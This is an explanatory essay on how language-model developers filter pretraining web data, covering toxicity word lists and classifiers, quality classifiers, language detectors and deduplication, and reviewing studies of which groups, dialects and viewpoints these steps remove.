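*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and datasets to find out how developers remove harmful text before training. The table shows the approaches most relevant here, with some of the models the paper lists under each.

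| How the developer removes harmful text | Models in the survey |
|---|---|
| Word lists or other hand-written rules | T5 (using C4), Falcon, Gemma |
| Toxicity classifier | OLMo (using Dolma), Qwen, Gemma, Yi-Lightning |
| List of banned websites | Falcon |
| Internal safety policy | Gemini, Llama 3, EXAONE 3.5 |
| No method mentioned | GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Mixtral |

The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to what their makers do now. Developers listed under "No method mentioned" may still have used a filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that disclosure had declined over time. Earlier teams often released their filters, while more recent reports tend to include only a sentence or two about removing unsafe content. The released filters are therefore the best available evidence, but it's unclear how closely they resemble the ones used for today's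 most widely used models.

Developers who named their tools in reports mostly named the same few. They used Perspective for Gemini and for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and profanity-check, a free program, for the Pile, an open dataset. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran Perspective, profanity-check, the Dolma hate classifier and two word lists on samples of Common Crawl, and counted how many mentions of named people each would remove.

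Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, flagged 459 sentences, while profanity-check flagged 2,155 and the Dolma classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Two developers who each say they "removed toxic content" may therefore have removed mostly different text.

The five most frequent matches on the C4 word list included "dick", which is also a man's name, and the sample consisted of sentences that name people. The other list came from Hatebase, an online database of hate speech. Its most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to", so it would presumably flag many history pages and wedding announcements.

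Every word list and toxicity classifier in the test removed a larger share of mentions of Western women than of Western men. The C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. It removed a smaller share of mentions of people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, at 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men.

The gap between women and men may have an innocent explanation, because a filter that removed only pornography would produce a similar gap. Pornographic actor was the most frequently removed occupation among Western women, though it wasn't among their most common occupations in the unfiltered text. A filter that also removed a lot of ordinary text about women could leave a model with a distorted picture of them, but the percentages alone aren't enough to distinguish the two cases.

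### Four filters and three guardrails on the same sentences

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, also led by Stranisci, is the most detailed recent audit and uses the same August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. It tested four filters on about 100,000 web documents: the C4 and Hatebase lists, the Dolma classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also tested three guardrails that screen finished models: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and an academic model called MD-Judge.

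The audit found mentions of gender, nationality and named people in individual sentences, then recorded how often each system flagged the sentences about each group. These are the percentages for some of the groups:

| Sentences mentioning | C4 list | Hatebase list | Dolma classifier | HateBERT | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
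| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 0.1 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 0.2 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Central Americans | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| Western Europeans | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

These figures are the basis for the audit's conclusion that the systems flag harmless text about marginalised groups too often. However, only one of the four filters, the C4 word list, flagged sentences about transgender people more often than sentences about cisgender people. The Hatebase list and the Dolma classifier flagged them slightly less often, so a developer using Dolma's classifier would not have had this problem, at least on this sample.

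The percentages are also much higher than any in the earlier benchmark, where the C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women. They are higher because the audit counted only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The C4 list flagged 76.8% of those sentences that were about transgender people, not 76.8% of all sentences about transgender people.

With this denominator, even the direction of the gap is uncertain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the web sample had 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 1,000 about cisgender people, and the four filters together flagged 50 of the first and 100 of the second. The C4 list would then have flagged about 38 sentences about transgender people and about 48 about cisgender people, so its overall rate would be lower for transgender people. The finding about women is better supported, because the earlier benchmark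 counted all mentions of named people and still showed a gap. There is no such check for transgender people.

All three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people more often, but this may reflect how the sentences were selected. The guardrails were run on the same preselected sentences, and more of the ones about transgender people had been included because they matched the C4 list, which is mostly about sex. If those sentences contained more sexual language, a guardrail that reacts to sexual language would flag more of them, whoever they were about. Two of the guardrails agreed with the C4 list fairly well, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

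The figures for Central America, which includes Mexico in the United Nations grouping, look like an artefact. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, while the Dolma classifier flagged 8.1% and HateBERT 0.4%. The guardrails, which don't use the list, flagged between 65.9% and 98.7%, so the cause is probably not a quirk of the list, such as a listed word that is common in harmless text about the region. It is more likely, though the audit doesn't test this, that the sample contained a batch of pornographic or escort pages that use nationalities as search terms. C4's sexual word list and the guardrails would catch such pages, while classifiers trained mainly to detect hate would miss them. Reading a few dozen of the sentences would probably settle the matter.

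Two linguistics students judged 500 of the audit's sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. The Dolma classifier, for example, flagged a sentence about doctors scraping a wart to examine it. The students wanted to keep 76 sentences for practical information of this kind and 54 because they expressed a political viewpoint.

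These rates probably overstate how often the filters are wrong. The researchers chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the sample likely underrepresents clear cases of abuse, which several systems would flag. They also asked the students what harm would follow from *removing* each text, which may have made the students more inclined to keep texts, much as the dialect hint may have affected the workers in the 2019 experiment. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences (a kappa of 0.46, which is only moderate), and their reasons conflicted. They marked one advertisement for sexual services for removal because it treated sex workers as a commodity, but chose to keep a fairly similar one because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented.

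Tests on single sentences understate how much text is lost when a pipeline removes whole documents. C4's rule would remove a long article about transgender health care because of one flagged sentence, while Dolma's rule would remove only that sentence.

### The case for filtering, and what these filters miss

There are still good reasons to filter web text. Pretraining teaches a model to predict whatever is in its training data, and Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit text in Common Crawl, even after filtering. Sexual content involving minors is the clearest case for removal. Possessing it can be a crime, and a developer would be right to accept many false alarms to keep it out. Hate speech and degrading stereotypes are harder to define, but they mostly target the same groups that lose text to over-flagging.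 A Black teenager using a chatbot is better served by a model that hasn't learned racial abuse and was trained on enough AAL to understand the question.

Over-flagging is harder to defend because these filters also miss a lot of harmful text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched C4 for toxic language in two ways. Matching against a list of offensive terms found it in 0.01% of documents, which is unsurprising because C4 had already been filtered with a blocklist. A classifier marked 5.75% of documents as toxic. The true share could be well below that, because the classifier makes mistakes and a document counted as toxic if any one sentence was. But people can easily write hateful text without using a listed word, and a blocklist won't catch it.

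The 2026 audit found similar gaps. It also ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, and each guardrail marked between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe. MD-Judge put 2,948 of these under toxicity and representation, the category that most of the filters are meant to cover. Most of Llama Guard's flags were for privacy and intellectual property, which none of the four filters is built to detect.

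The students often disagreed with the guardrails, so the guardrails' verdicts shouldn't be taken as a count of harmful sentences. For example, one sentence that passed every filter accused the Democratic Party of letting in foreigners to win votes. All three guardrails marked it as unsafe, but the students listed it among the political viewpoints worth keeping. Passing such a sentence is a failure only if the developer wanted the filter to remove it, and few of the technical reports in the survey are specific enough to tell.

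Stereotypes are probably the hardest to filter, because they can be spread across thousands of polite sentences. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. About 73% of these words were positive in paragraphs containing "Jewish", compared with about 66% in those containing "Arab". The difference varied by source, from 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles to almost nothing in Al Jazeera articles. All of this text had passed the blocklist, and most of the sentences would presumably pass a toxicity classifier too. To change the balance, a developer would have to decide which sources to include and in what proportions.

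## What quality classifiers and language detectors remove

Without its two swear words, the football post would pass a blocklist and probably a toxicity classifier too. A quality classifier or a language detector could still remove it. A quality score depends on the whole text, including its vocabulary, length and subject. The evidence on both kinds of filter again comes from open tools and researchers' reconstructions.

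### How a quality classifier works

Developers usually build a quality classifier in five steps:

1. They choose reference text, such as Wikipedia articles.
2. They take a random sample of ordinary web pages as a contrast.
3. They fit a simple model that tells the two apart.
4. They run the model on every page they have collected, which gives each page a score.
5. They keep the pages with the highest scores.

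The quality classifier learns only how the reference text differs from the average web page. Nobody labels any page as good or bad, and the contrast sample contains plenty of good writing.

The model is often a logistic regression, which has a weight for each word or short phrase. The weight is positive if the phrase is more common in the reference text and negative if it is more common in the contrast sample. To score a page, the program adds up the weights of the phrases on it and converts the total, z, into a number between 0 and 1:

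score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of −2 gives 0.12.

The best-known early example is the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, describes a logistic regression whose reference text was Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI did not use a fixed threshold. It drew a random number for each page and kept the page if the number was larger than 1 minus the score. The numbers came from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones, so the chance of keeping a page was:

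chance = (2 − score)^(−α)

A larger α makes the filter stricter. OpenAI chose 9, which favoured high scores but let in some pages unlike the reference text. *The Pile* (2021), which documents the open dataset of that name, used the same rule with α set to 3, because its makers needed more text. These are the chances that the formula gives:

| Score | Chance of keeping the page, α = 9 | Chance of keeping the page, α = 3 |
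|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |

The Pile used its own classifier and kept 24% of pages at α = 3. It would have kept 6% at α = 9. Many later developers keep only the top-scoring share of pages, so a low-scoring page has no chance of being included.

### What the score measures

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that a quality classifier only partly selects web pages for their similarity to the reference text. An ideal classifier's score depends on how common a kind of text is in the reference text divided by how common it is on the web. If this ratio is r, the score is r ÷ (1 + r).

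Suppose, with invented numbers, that match reports make up 1 in 1,000 reference documents and 4 in 1,000 web pages. The ratio is 0.25, so a typical match report scores 0.2. If match reports in dialect make up 1 in 100,000 reference documents and 4 in 10,000 web pages, their ratio is 0.025 and their score is about 0.02. The score would be the same however well the reports were written.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on web text filtered with several kinds of reference text. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but past a certain point it made most of the models worse at predicting the reference text itself. In another experiment, they built a reference set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set scored 50.1%, while one trained on web pages that a classifier selected by comparison with it scored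 53.8%. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from removing pages unlike the reference text, and less from collecting more pages like it.

They also tested whether the score behaves like a measure of quality. They reason that if one dataset is really cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean text should learn faster, and so predict even the dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when the dirty text was pages that a classifier had ranked lower. They suggest that the score is closer to a measure of style or subject.

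This is a good argument for using these classifiers to remove obvious junk, and a much weaker one for keeping only the top few percent. But limiting them to junk removal does little to protect dialect writing. If the reference text contains almost no dialect, the ratio for dialect writing is close to zero, and the classifier treats it much like junk.

### The *DataComp-LM* and FineWeb-Edu classifiers

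Li and colleagues took the reference text for the *DataComp-LM* classifier from the model-written answers in OpenHermes and from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The classifier scores pages on their single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so a page scores well if its wording resembles a helpful explanation. It therefore passes on some of the style of an existing chatbot, along with the tastes of Reddit users who upvote explanations.

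FineWeb-Edu uses ratings instead of a reference text. Meta's Llama 3 rated a set of web pages for educational value on a five-point scale, and a much smaller model then learned to predict the ratings, because running Llama 3 on the whole web would cost too much. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) prints the instructions, which told Llama 3 to judge whether a page would be useful for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". A fourth point requires "a clear and consistent writing style" and concepts that are not too advanced for grade school pupils. A common threshold for keeping a page is 3.

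The people who wrote the prompt therefore set the standard, and Llama 3's scores determined how it was applied. The standard is narrow. A court judgment, a love poem and the football post could score low even if they were excellent, because none of them is a school lesson. Using this standard to filter general training data means that text must be suitable for the classroom to be included, a requirement that would be harmless in a search engine for teachers.

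The same standard has spread beyond English. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the FineWeb-Edu prompt for other languages, adding only information about the language.

Human readers may apply the instructions more strictly than a language model does. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), master's students rated 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu criteria. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below those from a later version of Llama 3. These were pages whose scores had changed a lot after rewording, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

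In their paper's main experiment, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two NVIDIA classifiers for NeMo Curator. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas they tested. The NVIDIA scores rose by more. Depending on the classifier, about 5–7% of pages that had failed a threshold of 3 passed it after rewriting.

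Some of that rise may be deserved, since a tidier page can be easier to learn from. A rewriting model may also change the content by dropping clutter or adding errors. But if the facts stayed roughly the same, the classifier was partly scoring encyclopedic style. A local historian who writes as she talks would be at a disadvantage against one who writes like Wikipedia, even if both know the same things.

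### School newspapers in rich and poor areas

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested whether GPT-3's filter scored writing from some communities higher than writing from others. They rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suited the test because they are similar in kind and have known locations, which let the researchers match each school to census data.

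They compared the average scores of 968 schools while controlling for several factors at once. Each of the following went with a score about one percentage point higher:

- an urban share of the county's population 14 points higher
- a share of adults with degrees 17 points higher
- local home values twice as high
- a school four times as large

These effects are small, and the full set of factors explains only 14% of the variation between schools, but the effects add up. By the same estimates, a school in a fully urban county, where the share of graduates is 50 points higher and home values are four times as high, would score about 12 points above a school in a fully rural county.

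GPT-3's random rule could turn that gap in scores into a large difference in how many articles are kept. An article that scores 0.30 has a 0.84% chance of being kept, while one that scores 0.18 has a 0.46% chance. The retention ratio is 0.54, lower than the 0.62 that Dodge and colleagues' figures give for AAL under the C4 blocklist. These scores are only illustrative, because articles from one school vary widely, but they show why a gap in average scores can understate a gap in retention.

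The subject of an article affected its score more than its location did. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The football post might therefore score higher than its style would suggest, because of its subject.

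Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with other ideas of quality:

- **Accuracy.** They scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable or unreliable. The two groups had no statistically significant difference in scores.
- **Exam marks.** On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the correlation with the examiners' marks was only 0.12. The essay question predicted the score far better. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored much higher than essays on whether to travel in a group.
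- **Literary prizes.** Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and even below fan fiction.

The result on accuracy is the most worrying for a model's values, if those include what it treats as true. A quality classifier can easily accept a false news story written like a newspaper article and may reject a true account written the way a teenager writes.

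The schools weren't a representative sample. All of them had working websites built on the same template, which probably excludes the poorest schools, and the writers were all American students. The study also examined a filter from 2020, so its exact numbers don't carry over to newer classifiers with different reference text.

### Ten filters on ten million websites

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) covered many more kinds of writer in *AboutMe*. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used that page to work out who had made each site and where. They then ran ten filters, six for quality and four for language, on another page from each site.

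One of the quality filters is a set of hand-written rules from DeepMind's Gopher model. It checks length, repetition, symbols and the presence of common English words such as "the" and "with". These are its highest and lowest removal rates for each kind of group:

| Grouped by | Highest removal rate | Lowest removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Fashion, 47% | Law, 19% |
| Occupation or role | Jewellery designers, 42% | Counsellors, 16% |
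| Region | Eastern Asia, 31% | Northern Europe, 26% |

The gap between fashion and law is large, but most of it may be reasonable. When Lucy and colleagues read pages from the subjects that lost the most, they found many lists of product names and pages that had probably relied on pictures. A list of dress sizes teaches a model little about fashion. But a developer who wants a model to know about clothes and jewellery may need to find text about them elsewhere, because these rules remove nearly half of the pages.

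To test the quality classifiers, the researchers simulated a developer who keeps only the top 10% of pages. If a classifier treated all groups equally, it would keep 10% of each group's pages. A classifier that used Reddit-linked pages as its reference text kept 43% of game developers' pages and 35% of data scientists' pages. One that used Wikipedia kept 33% of sopranos' pages. When the researchers simulated removing only the bottom 10%, the Wikipedia classifier removed 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma" and 19% by those who called themselves "mama", about twice the average rate.

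These preferences mostly reflect what the reference text contains. Reddit users link to a lot of pages about software, and Wikipedia has many articles about musicians. People who write about raising children are at a disadvantage because their subject and style are uncommon in an encyclopedia.

A filter's effect depends on its method as well as its reference text. One of the ten filters, from *CCNet* (2019), also uses Wikipedia as the standard, but it scores each page by how well a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts it. The subjects it tended to keep were much closer to those kept by a language detector than to those kept by the Wikipedia classifier. Two datasets described as "filtered for similarity to Wikipedia" could therefore be quite different.

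Nearly every filter removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even on the same subject. The researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can pay editors. They also found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on quality, but the relationship was small. Overall, subject influenced quality scores more than region or type of author did.

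### English that detectors miss

The language detector in *CCNet* learned from Wikipedia, a collection of example sentences and a news site. If no language scores above 0.5, the pipeline discards the page. Other pipelines use different detectors and thresholds.

Lucy and colleagues tested four language detectors on their English websites. CLD2, which the Pile's makers used, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Part of the difference comes from subject matter, since 29% of the East Asian sites were in a single group about products and equipment, which scored poorly everywhere. But after the researchers controlled for subject and length, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four detectors.

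Some of the rejected passages were ordinary English containing names of people, places and products that the detector took for another language. Others came from pages that mixed languages, such as an English page with a Chinese translation underneath. A detector that classifies the whole page at once can discard the English along with the Chinese. Checking each paragraph separately would probably save much of this text, but it would take more computation.

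The ratio of 2.4 translates into a small difference in which pages remain, because CLD2 removed only about 5% of all pages in this test. If it had removed 4% of Northern European pages, for example, it would have removed 9.6% of East Asian ones, so East Asian pages would have been kept at 0.94 times the Northern European rate. But the study included only pages that another detector had already scored above 0.5 for English, so the total loss from both detectors could be considerably larger.

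These filters mainly remove English as people in Asia use it, with local names and switches between languages. The remaining pages could still include plenty about Asia, but more of that text would come from writers elsewhere.

### African American Language in twelve datasets

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, measured how much AAL is left in 12 open datasets. They used the same tweet-based detector as Dodge and colleagues, and examined samples of the largest datasets. These are some of the results:

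| Dataset | Documents tagged as mostly AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| *DataComp-LM* | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 has had little filtering because its makers publish quality scores and leave filtering to users. Its estimate is also the least certain, at ±0.09 percentage points.

The most useful comparison is between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, the subset of FineWeb that the educational classifier selected. The share of documents tagged as AAL fell from 0.03% in FineWeb to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, so the classifier was roughly thirty times less likely to keep a tagged document than an average one.

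Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, half tagged as African American Language (AAL) and half as White-aligned English. Thirteen gave the AAL documents lower scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia in their reference text, which is surprising if AAL scores poorly because Wikipedia contains so little dialect.

A possible explanation is that many of the tagged documents weren't in AAL. Three native speakers of AAL with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the tagged texts from C4. They found features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts where the detector was 50–60% confident, but in only 23.0% of those where it was over 90% confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or the names of rap artists. Wikipedia has a lot of text about musicians, so a Wikipedia classifier might score such pages well for reasons unrelated to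 dialect.

This weakens the test of 16 filters. The researchers chose documents that the detector was at least 80% confident were AAL, but native speakers had confirmed fewer than a third of such documents in C4. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4, most of the "AAL" documents in the test were not AAL, and some of the filters may have been right to reject lists of search terms. The AAL documents were also shorter on average, and most quality classifiers give shorter documents lower scores. The same doubt applies to the ratio of 0.03 for FineWeb-Edu, since a list of rappers' names has little educational value.

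A second experiment avoided the tagging problem for some texts by using recorded conversations with AAL speakers, as well as rap lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations higher than the other two sources. The filters may therefore be less likely to remove everyday speech than the first test suggests, but little of it is on the web. The experiment compared kinds of AAL with one another, so it can't show whether the filters would treat an AAL conversation differently from a similar one in standard English.

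These findings and the work on toxicity make it likely that many common filters remove AAL more often than comparable text, though the size of the effect is much less certain. A document can also contain genuine AAL features and still be a poor example of the language. The native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those didn't look human-written, and others were company social media posts imitating the style. Loosening a filter would bring back some of this text too.

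### Political viewpoint

Quality classifiers can increase the amount of political text. GPT-3's filter gave high scores to students' articles about the presidential election, and *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) found that both the *DataComp-LM* and FineWeb-Edu classifiers raised the share of pages about politics. It is harder to tell whether the classifiers favour one political side.

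GPT-3's filter may have favored some political viewpoints. Reddit users chose the pages in WebText, and Gururangan and colleagues note that in 2016, 43% of Reddit users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. The most common sources in an open copy of WebText included the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*. School newspapers in counties that voted Democratic also scored higher on average, but those counties are more urban and have more graduates, which could explain the higher scores without any preference for a viewpoint.

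*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* reports between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the four finished pretraining datasets it examined. The ratio was highest in the two datasets the paper describes as the least curated, the Pile (2.55) and RefinedWeb (2.27). Olmo 3's main pretraining data had a ratio of 1.77, and the more heavily filtered data for its next stage had a ratio of 1.66.

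The most filtered data had less of the leftward skew, the opposite of what we would expect if filtering were the main cause. The paper concludes that curation has a limited effect on the overall direction. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because the datasets also differ in their sources and dates. A particular classifier could still shift the balance on some issues. For example, the four datasets leaned the same way on foreign policy and economic policy, but by significantly different amounts.

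### Higher benchmark scores

The main defence of quality classifiers is that they raise benchmark scores. Wettig and colleagues confirmed the benefit by training otherwise identical models with one billion parameters on differently selected web text:

| How they selected the training text | Average of nine benchmarks | MMLU | HellaSwag | Social IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, after basic cleaning | 51.6 | 30.3 | 57.5 | 49.9 |
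| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 54.2 | 34.3 | 56.0 | 47.9 |
| *DataComp-LM* classifier | 55.1 | 33.4 | 59.0 | 50.7 |
| A chosen mix of topics and formats | 54.6 | 32.7 | 60.1 | 49.3 |

A gain of about three points on average is worth having, and users of every background benefit from a more capable model.

The averages include some losses, however. The FineWeb-Edu classifier improved the exam-style results but lowered scores on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday events, and on Social IQA, the test about people's motives. Both classifiers also raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting held-out text, from 12.1 to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu and to 14.0 with *DataComp-LM*.

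Much of the gain also doesn't require judging individual pages. For the model in the last row of the table, Wettig and colleagues selected training text only by topic and format, such as tutorials about health, and chose pages at random within each category. That model did slightly better on average than the one that used the FineWeb-Edu classifier. In a separate test, they copied the FineWeb-Edu classifier's mix of topics and formats and again chose pages at random within each category. This reproduced 84% of the classifier's average gain. The same test with *DataComp-LM*'s classifier reproduced only 35%.

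Choosing at random within categories would disadvantage minority dialects less, because a health tutorial in AAL would have the same chance of being kept as any other health tutorial. Developers might still remove dialect text by cutting formats that probably contain more of it, such as comment sections. Combining a good mix of categories with a quality classifier gave the best benchmark averages, around 56, so developers who care only about benchmarks still have a reason to use both.

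Stricter filtering doesn't always improve benchmark scores. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) compared models trained on equal amounts of text filtered with GPT-3's method at six levels of strictness. According to Gururangan and colleagues, aggressive filtering made the models worse at the test tasks.

Part of the measured gain may come from leaked test questions. *Gaperon* (2025) hid 35 benchmark documents among about 100,000 web documents and ranked them all with several classifiers. The *DataComp-LM* classifier ranked every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would make any such questions in the raw data about 20 times as common in the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) found 27.7% of MMLU entries in the *DataComp-LM* dataset, so leaks are common enough for this to matter. Neither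 result shows how many points of the gain come from leaks.

None of these nine benchmarks tests whether a model understands AAL, English with Chinese place names or a teenager's account of a school event, and neither do the benchmarks DatologyAI used. Adding such tests would help, but developers can also learn a lot by reading the text they discard. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish language model whose developers first kept only pages that their quality classifier labelled 3 or higher. When they examined the pages labelled 2, they found that most were genuine news, recipes and articles, so they lowered the threshold to keep them.

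## How deduplication and machine rewriting change what is left

Deduplication compares pages with one another, while a quality classifier scores each page on its own, so whether deduplication removes the football post depends on what else is in the collection. Rewriting then changes the words of the pages that remain. Both steps affect how much of each kind of writing a model learns from, even though developers don't use them to choose between groups or opinions.

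### Finding copies

Exact copies are easy to find. A program runs each document through a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same number. If two documents get the same number, the program keeps one. But changing a single comma changes the number, so this method keeps both copies of a news story that two papers print under different headlines.

To find near-copies, many developers use a method called MinHash. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes a typical version:

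1. The program splits each page into overlapping sequences of five words.
2. It turns every sequence into a number with a hash function and keeps only the lowest number. It repeats this with 112 different hash functions, which gives each page a signature of 112 numbers.
3. It divides the signature into 14 bands of eight numbers.
4. It treats two pages as copies if all eight numbers match in at least one band.

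The lowest numbers reveal how similar two pages are. Imagine putting all the sequences from both pages into one pool. Each sequence is equally likely to get the lowest number, and the two pages have the same lowest number only if that sequence appears on both. The chance of a match is therefore the pages' similarity, *s*, which is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the pool. With *b* bands of *r* numbers each, the chance that the program treats the pages as copies is:

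P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

If two pages have a similarity of 0.8, all eight numbers in a band match with probability 0.8^8, or 0.168, so a band fails to match with probability 0.832. All 14 bands fail with probability 0.832^14, or about 0.08, so the program has a 92% chance of finding the copy.

The last column of this table applies the formula to the football post. In this hypothetical case, the club's newsletter reprinted the post with some words changed, none of them close together. A 600-word text has 596 five-word sequences, and each changed word alters five of them.

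| Similarity | Chance of being treated as copies | Words changed in the reprint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 98.8% | 10 |
| 0.80 | 92% | 13 |
| 0.75 | 77% | 17 |
| 0.70 | 56% | 21 |
| 0.50 | 5% | 40 |

If the newsletter's editor had turned the dialect into standard English, changing one word in fifteen, the program would probably keep both versions. A quality classifier might then remove only the original.

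The number and size of the bands also affect which texts match. RefinedWeb used 450 bands of 20 hashes, which takes much more computing than FineWeb's settings but gives a sharper cut-off. By the same formula, a reprint with 21 changed words has a 30% chance of matching under RefinedWeb's settings, compared with 56% under FineWeb's.

FineWeb's program also links matches into chains. If page A matches page C, and C matches page B, all three go into one group even if A and B don't match each other. The program then keeps one page from the group at random. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) instead kept the most recently crawled copy, so if a newspaper lightly revises an old article, the model learns from the revised version. Fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 remained.

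### Deduplication as weighting

Pretraining gives every copy of a text the same weight, so widely repeated texts have more influence on the model. Deduplication removes that extra influence. If 5,000 sites carry a press release and one site carries a football post, the press release has 5,000 times the influence of the post before deduplication, and the two have equal influence afterwards.

There are good reasons to deduplicate. Wang and colleagues cite research in which deduplication made training more efficient, reduced how much text models memorised and made it harder to extract private information from them. Much text is also repeated for reasons unrelated to its merit. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives as examples software licences that differ only in the names, and filler text that websites publish to attract search engines.

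People copy some texts because they value them. Thousands of congregations may post the same passage of scripture, and hundreds of newspapers may print the same agency report because they trust the agency. A program that reduces every group of copies to one page treats the scripture and the report the same way as a copied advertisement. Whether that is fairer than counting every copy depends on whether a model should reflect how widely people repeat a text, which engineers can't determine by choosing a similarity threshold.

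The deduplication method also affects which repeated texts become less common in the data. MinHash compares whole pages, so it wouldn't usually remove a verse quoted in a thousand different sermons. RefinedWeb also cut exact repeated passages out of pages, which could remove a long quotation from a sermon and leave the commentary.

Developers can keep more than one copy of a page without keeping them all. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual dataset, recorded how many copies each page had before removing the extras, then used those counts to decide which pages to repeat. This helped even in languages where deduplication alone had brought little or no improvement. *CulturaX* (2023), another multilingual dataset, skipped deduplication for languages with fewer than about 100,000 documents, to avoid shrinking their data further.

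### Removing copies across years of crawls

FineWeb was built from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken over about ten years, and many pages appeared in dozens of them. The team first removed copies across all the snapshots, starting with the newest and working backwards. This took out as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. The team had expected that removing more copies would give a better dataset, but a model trained on a sample of the result was barely better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

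To find out why, they trained two models on text from a single 2013 snapshot. One used the 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication. The other used text that had been removed, which they then deduplicated only within that snapshot. The removed text produced the better model. When they read samples, they found more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text in the pages they had kept than in those they had removed.

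The order of removal probably explains this. A good page from 2013 that was still online in 2023 stayed in the newest snapshot and disappeared from the older ones. That left the 2013 snapshot mainly with pages that had since vanished or changed, many of them junk.

The makers then deduplicated each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on them matched one trained on RefinedWeb. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small groups can do harm. They also tried adding lighter methods, such as keeping one page per web address, but each lowered the scores.

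Deduplicating each snapshot separately gives extra weight to pages that stay online. A page that appears unchanged in 60 snapshots can enter the dataset 60 times. This favours people and organisations who can keep a website online for a decade. If the football club let its site lapse after two years, the match report would count for less than an equally good one in a newspaper's permanent archive.

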